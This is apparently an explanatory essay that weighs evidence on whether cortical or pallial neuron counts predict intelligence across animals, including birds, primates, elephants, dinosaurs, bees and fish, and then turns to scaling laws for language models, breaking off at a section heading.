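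A further problem is that 23 of the 36 species were primates. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, a later analysis of the same data, reports that MacLean's team found a significant link between brain size and scores among monkeys and apes (p < 0.01) but not among other mammals (p = 0.71). It also found that only monkeys and apes beat chance on the A-not-B task, but that comparison included one rodent species and three bird species, so it had little power to detect success in the others.

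The Asian elephant had the largest brain of any animal in the study, and it failed badly.

### Herculano-Houzel's case for cortical neurons

In *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, a Nautilus extract from her book *The Human Advantage*, Herculano-Houzel answers the elephant problem by arguing that brain size is the wrong measure. If neurons generate cognition, she argues, more neurons should bring more of it. She sees the mental differences between humans and other animals as differences of degree. Chimpanzees fish for termites with twigs, crows shape wire into tools, and magpies that were watched hiding food move it once the onlooker has gone.

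She used the African elephant to test the idea. She predicted that it would have about 3 billion neurons in the cortex and 21 billion in the cerebellum if its brain followed the rule for rodents, or 62 billion and 159 billion if it followed the rule for primates. She wrote that her hypothesis about absolute numbers of neurons would be disproved if the elephant had more neurons than a human. She expected the human lead to be clearest in the cortex. But because the cortex and cerebellum work together, she also expected cognitive ability to track the number of neurons in either part, or in the whole brain, equally well.

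The elephant has more neurons than a human in total, but fewer in its cortex. By Herculano-Houzel's own test, this disproved the whole-brain version of the hypothesis. She concluded that the cortex must be what matters, since otherwise people would have to accept that elephants are more capable than humans. The inference is reasonable, but she drew it from the result, so the same result cannot also confirm it. Humans and elephants also differ in many other ways.

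Herculano-Houzel's revised claim is that the number of cortical neurons is the "main limitation" on a species' cognitive abilities. A species could still do badly on a particular test for other reasons. In her interview with Muehlhauser, she added that the cerebellum must have enough neurons to shape activity in the cortex, and that the neurons that set the limit are probably those in the associative areas, which include the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain.

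Herculano-Houzel's claim yields a testable ranking of species. She finds it more plausible than a ranking by brain mass, which puts giraffes above many primates. Some of its predictions are surprising. Based on the neuron counts by Jardim-Messeder and colleagues, a brown bear should be about as capable as a cat, and a raccoon nearly as capable as a dog. But she acknowledged that the measurements of ability needed to check the whole ranking did not exist.

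Cortical neuron counts do not explain the elephant's failure as well as she suggests. She thinks the elephant may lack the prefrontal neurons that such tasks require. But the African elephant has more than three times as many cortical neurons as the rhesus macaque, which passed 80% of its cylinder trials, so her explanation works only if the elephant has unusually few neurons in its prefrontal cortex. It also assumes that a count from an African elephant applies to Asian elephants. She offers less serious explanations as well, including that the elephant enjoyed annoying its caretakers. The elephant may indeed have been poorly motivated, and one test cannot rule that out.

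### Crows, ravens and parrots

MacLean's team had tested only seven species of birds, none from the genus of crows and ravens. Kabadayi and colleagues gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws, with ten trials each. The ravens passed every trial, the jackdaws 97% and the crows 92%. Chimpanzees, whose brains are about 25 times as large as a raven's, had also passed every trial. The jackdaws did better than gorillas, which have brains more than 90 times as large.

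Absolute brain volume thus failed as a general predictor across birds and mammals, but it still worked among birds. When Kabadayi and colleagues added their three species to MacLean's seven, both absolute and relative brain volume predicted the scores, and absolute volume fitted better. They suggested that neuron numbers might explain why crows do as well as apes, but they had no counts to test this.

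Neuron counts for birds were published later the same year, and Herculano-Houzel then compared them with the cylinder scores. Success rose roughly with the number of neurons in the cortex or pallium. However, as Caspar and colleagues note, she did not use statistics that account for how closely species are related. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans all have large brains and all passed at least 94% of their trials, but they may have inherited both traits from one ancestor. Treating them as four separate pieces of evidence would then exaggerate the link. A phylogenetic regression corrects for this by testing whether the link holds beyond the resemblance expected between close relatives.

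Parrots posed a stronger challenge. They have as many neurons in the pallium as crows do, or more, and they often match crows and apes in other tests. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues, 2017) therefore predicted that parrots would do as well as crows and apes on the cylinder task, but the 38 parrots tested passed only 45% of their trials. Great green macaws did best, at 59%, followed by blue-throated macaws at 51%, African grey parrots at 34% and blue-headed macaws at 33%.

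The table lists some of the cylinder scores beside neuron counts from the previous section. The counts come from different individuals, and the macaw's brain volume and neuron count are from a close relative, the blue-and-yellow macaw.

| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Neurons in cortex or pallium | Trials passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 490 | 8–9 billion | 94% |
| Chimpanzee | 368 | 6–7 billion | 100% |
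| Great green macaw | about 20 | about 1.9 billion | 59% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89 | 1.7 billion | 80% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 1.2 billion | 100% |
| Dog | 87 | 530 million | 79% |

The raven's score is less puzzling when we compare neuron counts instead of brain volumes, because a chimpanzee has only five or six times as many neurons in its cortex as a raven has in its pallium. But the raven also scored higher than the macaque, which has more neurons, and the macaw scored lower than the dog despite having more than three times as many. The task is also too easy to separate the best species, since a chimpanzee can't score above 100% even if it is much more capable than a raven.

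The parrots' low scores may reflect the task more than the parrots' ability. Kabadayi and colleagues counted any touch on the tube as a failure, as earlier researchers had, but on video many touches were not aimed at the food. The birds seemed to be exploring, or perhaps were bored. When the researchers counted only touches aimed at the food, the average rose from 45% to 57%, and the great green macaws reached 77%.

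The parrots also learned quickly. The great green macaws were almost perfect from about the sixth trial, so an average over ten trials partly measured how fast they learned. All the African greys and blue-headed macaws were only about a year old. Human babies and infant monkeys fail similar tasks until a certain age, though the researchers found no overall effect of age among the parrots.

Even so, neuron counts don't fully explain the results. The corrected average is still far below the 96% that the crows, ravens and jackdaws scored under the stricter scoring, and African greys gained almost nothing from the correction. The researchers concluded that either the number of pallial neurons is a poor predictor of success on this task, at least within parrots, or the task is a poor test of self-regulation in some animals. They recommended testing the same species with several different tasks.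 *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* also suggests that very small brains may be enough for the cylinder task.

### Telling quantities apart

Bryer and colleagues examined a different skill, the ability to see which of two quantities is larger. They combined 49 studies of 672 animals from 33 species of birds and mammals. They measured the skill with the Weber fraction, *w*, which is smaller in animals that can detect smaller proportional differences. An animal with a *w* of 0.2 can tell 10 items from 12, while one with a *w* of 0.5 can tell 10 only from 15 or more.

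The measure comes from a simple model of perception. An animal's impression of *n* items varies from one occasion to the next, with a standard deviation of *w* × *n*. It chooses wrongly when the smaller quantity happens to seem larger. If the two impressions vary independently, the chance of a correct choice between *n*₁ and *n*₂ items is

Φ( |*n*₁ − *n*₂| ÷ *w*√(*n*₁² + *n*₂²) )

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations above its mean. For 10 and 12 items and a *w* of 0.2, this gives about 74%.

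Bryer and colleagues then tested explanations one at a time, allowing for how closely the species are related and for differences between individuals, studies and tasks. The strongest predictors were the density of neurons in the cortex (or the pallium in birds) and, among primates, the general ability scores from the earlier meta-analysis. Neuron density in the cerebellum also had an effect, but not when the analysis covered only primates. Relative brain volume, group size and the share of fruit in the diet had weaker effects. The total number of neurons in the cerebellum had no effect. The researchers did not list the number of neurons in the cortex among the strong or weaker predictors.

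This looks like evidence against Herculano-Houzel, but the study was a poor test of neuron number. The researchers had real counts for only 12 species. For the other primates they calculated the number of cortical neurons from brain mass, with the formula

cortical neurons = 37.8 million × (brain mass in grams)^0.891

For those species, the neuron count was estimated from brain mass, so it adds no information beyond brain mass. The finding about density rests on fewer species, because the researchers used only measured densities. Most of the effect in the cortex came from primates and birds, which have tightly packed neurons but may also differ from other animals in other ways that help with quantities.

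### New behaviour in wild birds

Caspar and colleagues know of only one study that has tested the link between neurons and cognition using both measured neuron counts and statistics that account for how closely species are related. Daniel Sol, Louis Lefebvre and colleagues published it in 2022. They compared isotropic fractionator counts for 111 bird species with more than 4,400 reports of wild birds eating new foods or using new feeding techniques. Lefebvre had spent more than 20 years gathering such reports, according to McGill University, where he is an emeritus professor.

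New behaviours are reported only if someone sees them, so the team allowed for the number of papers about each species. They also allowed for the size of each species' range, its migrations and whether it lives in cities or on islands. They left out owls, which are hard to observe at night, so the main analysis covered 99 species.

Birds with more neurons in the pallium had more reported innovations. The link held when the team controlled for body mass, and it was strongest for new techniques, which probably demand more thought than trying a new food. Neuron counts in the cerebellum predicted innovation less well, and counts in the brainstem, which has little direct part in cognition, were the weakest predictor. We would expect this pattern if the neurons that matter for innovation are the ones involved in thinking.

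Innovation was lower where neurons were more densely packed, the opposite of what Bryer and colleagues found for judging quantities. Larger bird brains tend to have more neurons but lower densities, and in this sample the number of neurons mattered more than their density.

Neuron counts also help explain why earlier studies found that innovation in birds rose with relative brain size but not with absolute brain size. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* attributes this result to large-bodied birds with poor cognitive skills, such as ostriches, emus and turkeys. Sol's team found that the number of neurons levels off in the largest bird brains, so an ostrich has fewer neurons than its brain size would suggest.

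These results apply to one kind of behaviour in one class of animals, and the measure has critics. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found no simple correlation between innovation and brain size in 144 species that people had introduced to new regions (r = −0.05). This does not contradict a link with neuron counts, but it shows that the pattern can easily disappear in a different sample. A species may also have few reported innovations because it has had few opportunities to innovate. The group that includes ostriches and emus has very small brains for its body size, yet *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* reports that some of these birds solved a new feeding problem that researchers gave them.

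Caspar and colleagues accept that innovation in birds is linked to neuron counts, but describe the counts as noisy predictors of cognition in general. They checked 16 papers that other researchers had cited as evidence of a close tie between forebrain neurons and cognition. None of the papers had used neuron counts, and most had discussed relative brain size or similar measures.

### The AI Impacts survey

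Tegan McCaslin, who carried out the AI Impacts survey, chose two monkeys and two parrots with similar numbers of neurons in the whole brain. The squirrel monkey has 3.2 billion and the blue-and-yellow macaw 3.1 billion. The owl monkey has 1.5 billion and the African grey parrot 1.6 billion. If the number of neurons mattered more than the design of the brain, the squirrel monkey and the macaw should both be more intelligent than the other two.

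McCaslin searched English-language journals for behaviour that might show intelligence in these species and their close relatives, leaving out anything that involved training or contact with people. She summarised each animal's behaviour in each category and, where she could, removed details that would identify the animal as a bird or a primate. The participants, recruited online, did not know the animals' brain sizes. They rated the "cognitive complexity" of each description on a ten-point scale, then rated from one to five how much evidence each category provided.

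AI Impacts reports 83 participants in its summary, but in describing its methods it says that it recruited 104 people and analyzed responses from only the 77 who showed that they had understood the instructions. In the table, a positive number means that the animal named first in the column heading scored higher, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Category | Squirrel monkey minus owl monkey | Macaw minus grey parrot | Squirrel monkey minus macaw | Owl monkey minus grey parrot |
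|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +3.7* | +3.6* | +0.1 | No tool use reported in either |
| Navigation and shelter | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0* | +1.0* |
| Social behaviour | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.9* |
| Care of young | Not measured | −0.4 | +0.1 | Not measured |

Participants rated tool use as the best evidence of intelligence. The two larger-brained animals did much better than the others in this category and were nearly equal to each other. Monkeys did better than parrots at navigation and finding shelter, which participants considered the least informative category, while parrots did slightly better in social behaviour. When AI Impacts weighted the categories by importance, the larger-brained animals did better overall, and neither monkeys nor parrots were consistently ahead.

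An earlier trial with a panel of six, including McCaslin and the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, produced similar results. The panel mostly ranked the squirrel monkey first, narrowly ahead of the macaw, with the grey parrot third and the owl monkey last.

Rating animals from written descriptions is a crude method. AI Impacts defended it with evidence that people can judge each other's intelligence somewhat. In one study, people's ratings of their spouses correlated at 0.6 with the spouses' test scores. In another, ratings by strangers who had watched a short video correlated at 0.38. But people have much more practice judging other people than judging parrots, and AI Impacts had no test scores for the four animals to check the ratings against.

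The bigger weakness is in the tool-use category. McCaslin found no reports of owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools in the wild, so participants compared a description of tool use with a statement that there was none. This probably exaggerated the gap, as AI Impacts acknowledged. Both animals are warier of new objects than the squirrel monkey and the macaw, and scientists have studied them less in the wild than the squirrel monkey. Grey parrots do use tools in captivity.

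The result depends almost entirely on that category. In the other three, doubling the number of neurons made no significant difference within either the monkeys or the parrots, and in navigation the smaller-brained animals scored slightly higher. The extra neurons may still have been useful. AI Impacts had found that a doubling was about the smallest difference that reliably showed up in primates' scores on laboratory tests, and a survey is much less sensitive than those tests.

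The survey is even less informative about cortical neurons, because it matched the animals on the number of neurons in the whole brain. If Herculano-Houzel is right, the parrots should have been rated somewhat higher than the monkeys, because more of their neurons are in the forebrain. The two were rated about the same, but with only four animals and such noisy ratings, that is very weak evidence against her.

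## Whether neuron number is the cause

The claim that neuron number explains intelligence can mean several things. The weakest version is that species with more neurons in the cortex or pallium tend to be more capable. A stronger version is that the count is enough to predict the ability of an untested species. The strongest version, and the only one about cause, is that adding neurons to a brain makes the animal more capable.

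A real correlation between neuron number and ability can still predict individual species badly. If the correlation is *r*, the spread of ability among species with the same neuron count is √(1 − *r*²) times the spread among all species. When *r* is 0.7, that factor is 0.71, so knowing a species' neuron count narrows the estimate of its ability by only 29%. Even a good predictor may not be a cause. Shoe size predicts how well children read because older children have bigger feet and read better.

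### Shared ancestry and body mass

Related species may have both many neurons and high scores because they inherited both from one ancestor, so researchers use phylogenetic regression. That ancestor may also have passed on a different diet, body or way of wiring the brain, any of which could explain the scores.

An ordinary regression fits the line

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*X* + ε

and assumes that the error ε for one species reveals nothing about the error for another. The phylogenetic version lets the errors of two species resemble each other, and the more evolutionary history they share, the stronger the expected resemblance. Twenty closely related species then carry much less weight than twenty distant ones. But the method corrects only for inherited resemblance. If some other trait changes whenever neuron number changes, the regression still cannot separate the two.

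Body mass is such a trait. Caspar and colleagues calculated in December 2025 that it explains 78–82% of the variation in the number of forebrain neurons across mammals, and about 60% across birds. The share rises within narrower groups, to around 90% in primates and 88% in parrots and songbirds. They suggest that larger bodies place greater demands on the forebrain, which handles signals from the senses, organs and muscles as well as thinking. In southern elephant seals, an extreme case, a male's brain averages 1,431 grams and a female's 899 grams. If the extra tissue contains extra neurons, anyone who thinks neuron number limits intelligence must either expect the males to be much cleverer or accept that many of those neurons serve the body.

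Large animals differ from small ones in many ways besides their neurons, which weakens the inference from neuron counts to intelligence. Greater body mass could raise neuron number and separately raise scores on cognitive tests. Neuron number and test scores would then correlate even if the extra neurons did not improve cognition.

The figures don't refute the inference either, because a large body might require more neurons, and those neurons might then make the animal more capable. In that case body mass would explain most of the variation in neuron number, but neuron number would still be the cause of ability. Researchers can test this by comparing animals of equal mass. Daniel Sol and colleagues adjusted for body mass statistically in their study of wild birds, and species with more pallial neurons still had more reported innovations. This is good evidence that body mass isn't the whole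 explanation, though only for one kind of behaviour in birds.

The percentages also understate the remaining variation, because researchers calculate them on logarithms. Suppose that the base-10 logarithm of neuron number has a standard deviation of 1 across mammals. If body mass explains 80% of the variation, the remaining standard deviation is √0.2, or about 0.45, so a mammal's neuron number would commonly differ from the number expected for its mass by a factor of about 2.8. Caspar and colleagues write that even humans have about as many forebrain neurons as expected for their body mass. Yet gorillas are heavier than humans and have about half as many cortical neurons. A gap of that size looks small on a logarithmic plot from mice to elephants, but it may matter a great deal for ability.

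### Predicting the mind of *Tyrannosaurus*

In *Theropod dinosaurs had primate-like numbers of telencephalic neurons* (2023), Herculano-Houzel estimated that *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which died out 66 million years ago, had up to 3.3 billion neurons in its telencephalon, the part of the forebrain that includes the pallium. That number is comparable to a baboon's. Based on the neuron count, she speculated that such animals made tools and had a culture.

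Brains rarely fossilise, so she estimated brain mass from the volume of the cavity inside the skull. She then estimated the number of neurons from that mass, using the relation between the two in living birds. She chose birds because *T. rex* and other theropods (the mostly meat-eating dinosaurs from which birds descend) seemed to have brains about as large for their bodies as birds do.

In 2024 Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, in *How smart was T. rex?*, disputed each step. Herculano-Houzel's highest figure assumes that the brain filled the whole cavity, as it nearly does in birds. In large alligators it fills only 31% to 42%, and they argued that most dinosaurs were built the same way. With a smaller brain, *T. rex* no longer stood out from reptiles in brain size for its body, so they saw little reason to give it the densely packed neurons of a bird. They fitted new equations that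 allow for ancestry:

- reptiles: neurons = 12.3 million × (brain mass in grams)^0.655
- birds, leaving out the group with the densest brains: neurons = 41.9 million × (brain mass in grams)^0.717

For a brain of 118 grams, the first equation gives 280 million neurons and the second 1.28 billion. The table shows how much the estimates for one adult skull depend on the assumptions.

| Researchers | Assumed brain mass | Assumed neuron density | Forebrain neurons |
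|---|---|---|---|
| Herculano-Houzel | 343 g | Bird | 3.3 billion |
| Herculano-Houzel | 343 g | Reptile | 446 million |
| Caspar and colleagues (2024) | 118–160 g | Bird | 1.3–1.6 billion |
| Caspar and colleagues (2024) | 118–160 g | Reptile | 280–342 million |

The choice between bird and reptile neuron density affects the estimated neuron count more than the choice of brain mass does, and no known feature of a fossil skull shows which density is right. A goldcrest, a short-tailed shrew and a painted turtle all have brains of about 0.37 grams, but the goldcrest has 164 million neurons, the shrew 59 million and the turtle 14 million. Caspar and colleagues preferred the reptile figures for *T. rex* but conceded that someone could in principle justify either.

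Gardner, Baker and colleagues (2025) improved the method in *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data*. Reading a value off a regression line ignores the unseen species' place in the family tree, even if the line itself accounts for ancestry. They added a correction based on how far the species' relatives lie above or below the line, giving close relatives the most weight. In simulations, corrected predictions from weakly correlated traits (*r* = 0.25) did about as well as predictions read off the line from strongly correlated ones (*r* = 0.75).

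Assuming that *T. rex* followed the reptile pattern, the method gave about 378 million neurons, with a 95% prediction interval from about 100 million to 1.3 billion. Even with density assumed, the upper end of that range is thirteen times the lower end. It is also higher than the count for a raven's pallium.

Even with a perfect neuron count, researchers would still have to justify inferring behaviour from it. Giraffes have about 1.7 billion forebrain neurons, more than capuchin monkeys or crows, and both of those groups include skilled tool users. The giraffe is a weak counterexample because researchers know little about what giraffes can do, but it shows how odd the inference looks when applied to a living animal. Pigeons are a better counterexample. Crows have 6 to 17 times as many pallial neurons as pigeons, yet Caspar and colleagues cite a review in which pigeons matched crows and monkeys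 in short-term memory and in judging numbers.

Tool use seems to depend on much besides the number of neurons. By a strict definition, it occurs in only 9 genera of birds and 20 of primates. The New Caledonian crow and the Hawaiian crow are the only members of the crow family known to make and use tools in the wild. Both live on remote islands and have unusually straight beaks, and their two eyes' fields of view overlap more than those of other crows. A crow-like neuron count in an extinct animal would therefore be poor evidence that it used tools.

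Jensen, Jacobs and colleagues, in *T. rex cognition was T. rex-like* (2025), found Herculano-Houzel's view too reductive, but they also rejected her critics' claim that forebrain neuron counts would reveal little about dinosaur cognition even if they could be estimated. They gave more weight to warm-bloodedness. On this hypothesis, warm-blooded animals need so much food that they evolved bigger brains, more densely packed neurons and better ways to plan their search for it.

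Caspar and colleagues replied in December 2025 that the fossils do not fit that explanation. Some lines of theropods were probably warm-blooded for about 150 million years yet kept small, reptile-like brains throughout, and some cold-blooded fish have brains very densely packed with neurons. Caspar and colleagues also denied having questioned the link between pallial neurons and ability. They said their objection was that the link is too loose to support conclusions about a particular species.

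By then the two groups agreed on most of what matters for prediction. Both hold that nobody can reliably infer a dinosaur's neuron density from its relative brain size, or accurately estimate how much of the skull cavity the brain filled in most dinosaurs. Both consider the resulting neuron counts unsuitable for inferring cognition, and both want to combine fossil evidence with evidence from the behaviour of living relatives. They still disagree about how well neuron counts indicate cognitive ability in living animals.

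We can't use *T. rex* to find out whether neuron number causes intelligence, because nobody can test one. Living parrots are a better test, and they did much worse on the cylinder task than Kabadayi and colleagues had predicted from the birds' neuron counts. The task may have suited parrots badly, but if neuron counts predict ability only on suitable tasks, they are of limited use for an unfamiliar animal.

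### Rival explanations

Dicke and Roth (2016), in *Neuronal factors determining high intelligence*, offer the best-known alternative to a plain neuron count. As Scott Alexander noted, their best match to intelligence among mammals combines the number of cortical neurons with packing density, the distance between neurons and signal speed. Together these determine how much information the cortex can process in a given time. At 10 metres per second, a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres and 1 millisecond to travel 1 centimetre.

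This would help explain why elephants do not match apes more closely, since elephants have sparse neurons and thinly insulated axons, which conduct slowly. But two of the four factors, neuron density and the distance between neurons, are almost the same thing, because the typical distance between neighbouring neurons falls as the cube root of their density rises. Grey matter in the human cortex has about 5.7 times as many neurons per milligram as in the elephant's, so elephant neurons should be about 1.8 times as far apart. The theory also includes neuron number as a factor, so it contradicts only the idea that number alone is enough.

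Neurons may also differ in what each can do, which a neuron count does not measure. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (Tore, Monni and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on living tissue removed from patients during surgery, usually for epilepsy or tumours. In one comparison, the maximum firing rate averaged 338 signals per second in human neurons and 215 in mouse neurons. Human neurons in the upper layers of the cortex also have about twice the total length of dendrites, and their synapses recover faster after heavy use. However, most of these comparisons are with mice and rats, so they do not show whether human neurons differ from those of chimpanzees.

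Others emphasise wiring. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) argue that all behaviour depends on networks that run through several parts of the brain, and that natural selection changed those parts together. Apes are a problem for explanations that count only neurons in the cortex, because their cerebellum expanded rapidly relative to the cortex on several branches of the family tree. Barton and Barrett consider the search for the best measure of brain power misguided, and liken it to arguing over whether engine size or number of cylinders better explains how engines work.

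Their deeper objection is that thinking cannot be separated from sensing and moving. One of their examples is that a baby who fails the A-not-B task can pass it if experimenters attach weights to its arms or stand it up instead of sitting it down. If such changes alter the result in babies, differences between the bodies of species could easily alter it too. This is a strong reason to distrust a single ranking of animals by intelligence, but a weaker objection to studies such as Sol's, which relate neuron numbers to one specific behaviour.

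Barron and Mourmourakis (2024) and Güntürkün and colleagues (2024) also doubt that neuron counts alone are decisive. According to Caspar and colleagues' summary of the argument, the problem is worst in comparisons between distantly related groups that differ greatly in body mass and brain organisation. Caspar and colleagues also note that Barron and Mourmourakis used problematic methods to estimate many of their neuron numbers.

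A narrower proposal is to count only associative neurons, which combine information from different senses and link it to decisions. Ströckens and colleagues reported in 2022 that crows have about as many pallial neurons as ostriches but about twice as many in the associative areas. That would explain why crows seem cleverer than ostriches. *Convergent evolution of complex brains and high intelligence* (Roth, 2015) extends a similar idea to insects and octopuses, whose brains have their own associative centres.

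Deciding which neurons qualify is difficult. Barton and Barrett point out that signals from the eyes spread through much of the primate cortex. The first visual area in a macaque is 51% the size of the human one, but the later visual areas are only 14% the size of ours. Those later areas also take part in attention, working memory and handling numbers. Counting them as visual rather than associative could change the result considerably.

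### Bees, octopuses and tool-using fish

A honeybee has about 960,000 neurons, less than a thousandth of the number in a raven's pallium. Yet *Does Size Matter?* (2026), a preprint that compares brains across the animal kingdom, collects findings that individual bees can count to four or five, recognise human faces and learn to apply the concepts "same" and "different" to new objects. Some abilities that sound advanced therefore need very few neurons. Extra neurons may still be useful, because bees are much less flexible than crows and do not transfer their skill at planning routes between flowers to unrelated problems.

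Bees fit Dicke and Roth's approach better, since bee neurons are extremely small and close together. But if density alone determined intelligence, a bee would be more intelligent than a person, and Dicke and Roth's result was for mammals. The associative account is supported by the mushroom bodies, a pair of centres in the insect brain that combine information from the senses and support learning. This evidence is a weak test of the explanations, because they differ on how much each factor should count and nobody has fixed the weights in advance.

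Octopuses raise a different problem, because whether their relevant neuron count is high or low depends on the theory. They solve problems and use tools, but most of their neurons are in the arms, and an amputated arm keeps exploring in complex ways. Someone interested in associative neurons would leave out the arms and look at the vertical lobe in the central brain. Barton and Barrett would include the arms, since they hold that controlling such a flexible body is part of how an octopus thinks.

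Evidence from fish seems at first to favour wiring over neuron number. Some wrasses carry shellfish to a rock and smash them open on it. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* compares three wrasse species, two of them tool users, with other bony fish. The telencephalon makes up 24% of brain mass in the wrasses and 15% in the others, but its share of the brain's cells is not significantly larger. The extra mass consists largely of fibres connecting the pallium with the inferior lobe, a structure that mammals and birds lack.

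Two details complicate this. The researchers compared shares rather than totals, but one of the tool users also has a high total. Its brain averaged 185 million cells, compared with 101 million in trout of nearly twice the body mass, though these counts include cells of all kinds, not just neurons. The cichlid whose fibres the researchers traced also had the same thick connections, yet nobody has reported tool use in cichlids. The connections may help a fish use tools, but they are evidently not enough on their own.

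### Why ten species cannot decide between the explanations

*Does Size Matter?* puts such cases into a single regression. It ranks ten kinds of animal by cognitive ability and tries to predict the ranking from their brains. Brain mass explained 39.2% of the variation, the number of neurons in the cortex or its counterpart explained 64.8%, and number and density together explained 91.8%. The preprint presents this as support for a theory that thinking depends mainly on electromagnetic fields in brain tissue rather than on signals between neurons.

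These percentages are very imprecise because they are based on ten cases. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a correlation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 91% for the share explained by neuron number, and roughly 0% to 81% for brain mass. The formula also assumes that the ten cases are independent, but some of the animals are much more closely related than others, and the preprint describes an ordinary regression with no correction for ancestry.

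Adding a predictor also raises the percentage even if the predictor is useless. On average, *k* predictors that are pure noise explain *k*/(*n* − 1) of the variation among *n* cases, which is 22% for two predictors and ten cases. Adding density improves the fit by more than this would lead us to expect, and by a standard test, a useless predictor chosen in advance would do as well only about once in 500 tries. But crows and bees were already famous for doing a lot with small, dense brains when density was chosen, and a theory devised to explain them will naturally fit a ranking that includes them.

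The ranking is a matter of judgement. Parrots scored at chance on the Primate Cognition Test Battery, but the preprint treats them as comparable to primates because they do well in other experiments. That is reasonable, but with only ten species, moving one or two can change the result. The density figures are also questionable. The February 2026 version gives about 240,000 neurons per milligram for the raven in a table and about 40,000 for the crow family in its text.

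Even a perfect fit would not support electromagnetic fields over the alternatives. Neuron number and density are also two of Dicke and Roth's factors, and density largely determines the distance between neurons, so the same regression would fit a theory based on short delays between neurons just as well. The preprint acknowledges that its correlations are consistent with simpler accounts. To separate the explanations, researchers would need species for which the theories predict different results, such as those with the same number of neurons but different conduction speeds. They would also need scores assigned by people who did not know the neuron counts. Caspar and colleagues expect large collaborations such as the ManyBirds Project to help.

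### Comparing members of one species

Comparing individuals of the same species removes most differences in ancestry, body plan and way of life. It also comes closer to showing what would happen if a brain gained neurons.

A 2015 analysis by Pietschnig and colleagues, cited in *Does Size Matter?*, found a correlation of about 0.24 between brain size and intelligence in humans. The square of this correlation is about 0.06, so brain size predicts about 6% of the variation in test scores. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average would score about 3.6 points above average. Brain size is nearly useless for predicting one person's score, because scores among people with the same brain size still have 97% of the spread found in the whole population.

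Scott Alexander's case for neuron number includes the correlation among people, but that correlation is between test scores and brain size. In the five women's brains that Lent's group counted, heavier brains did not tend to have more neurons. Health and upbringing could also affect both brain size and test scores. Still, a weak correlation among people is compatible with a large effect between species, because neuron number varies too little among people to explain much of the difference in their scores. The nine published counts of whole human brains differ by a factor of about 1.5 at most, whereas a human has more than 1,000 times as many cortical neurons as a mouse.

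The human studies also support the rival explanations. *Brain Anatomical Network and Intelligence* reports that people with higher IQ scores had more connections between brain regions and fewer steps on the path from one region to another. *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* links higher scores to faster signals and to longer, more complex dendrites. But *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter predict differences*, a brain-scanning study, links higher scores to sparser dendrites, as well as to bigger brains. The last two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the methods are very different, but they make it hard to name one feature of a neuron that produces higher intelligence.

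Animal studies can control more factors, but their results conflict. Caspar and colleagues report that a study of laboratory mice did not find that animals with more neurons performed better. The best evidence that extra neurons help comes from guppies. Researchers bred separate lines for larger and smaller brains, and Caspar and colleagues accept the results as evidence that more neurons improve performance within a species. Because the researchers chose which fish reproduced, the guppy study is much closer to an experiment than any comparison between crows and monkeys. But they selected for brain size, and breeding for a larger brain can also change its wiring, the size of its cells and other traits of the fish.

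## What scaling laws say about the size of artificial networks

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a network's loss to its parameter count, training data or training compute. Experiments support the premise that larger networks perform better if they also get enough training data. As networks grow, they get predictably better at guessing the next token, but their ability at any particular task improves less reliably.

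### How researchers fit a scaling law

Researchers choose one design, usually the transformer, and train versions of it with different numbers of parameters on text from the same source. They record each network's loss and fit a curve to the results. To test the curve, they train a larger network that was not used in the fit and compare its loss with the prediction.

When a language model predicts the next token, its loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 10% gives 2.30. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text.

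The best-known early scaling laws came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving the table of starting values for tokens out of the count. They found that the loss *L* fell with the number of parameters *N* as a power law:

*L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ *N*)^0.076

Going from 150 million to 1.5 billion parameters lowers the predicted loss by 16%, from 2.74 to 2.30. Any other tenfold increase also lowers it by 16%, because 10 to the power −0.076 is 0.84. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

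This formula applies only if neither data nor compute limits the training. The shape of the network made little difference to the loss. For example, a network with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers.

### Training compute

Training compute is roughly

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more operations per parameter to work out the corrections. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this against a detailed count for six networks and found differences of at most 10%.

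A developer with a fixed amount of compute therefore has to choose between a larger network and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the network larger. With ten times the compute, they favoured making the network about 5.5 times as large and training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. They wrote, "Big models may be more important than big data." Over the next two years, developers built much larger networks but trained most of them on about the same amount of text, around 300 billion tokens.

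Hoffmann and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, trained more than 400 networks and reached a different conclusion. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute and varied the size, so larger networks trained on fewer tokens. At each level of compute, the loss was lowest at some middle size, because smaller networks lacked capacity and larger ones had seen too little text. As compute increased, the best size and the best number of tokens rose at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a network should therefore be about 3.2 times as large and train on about 3.2 times as much text.

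Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each step of training changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually, and a network does best if the rate stops falling when training ends. Kaplan and colleagues had used a schedule of the same length for every network, which made shorter training look less effective than it was. Most of their networks were also much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

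### Why Chinchilla beat Gopher

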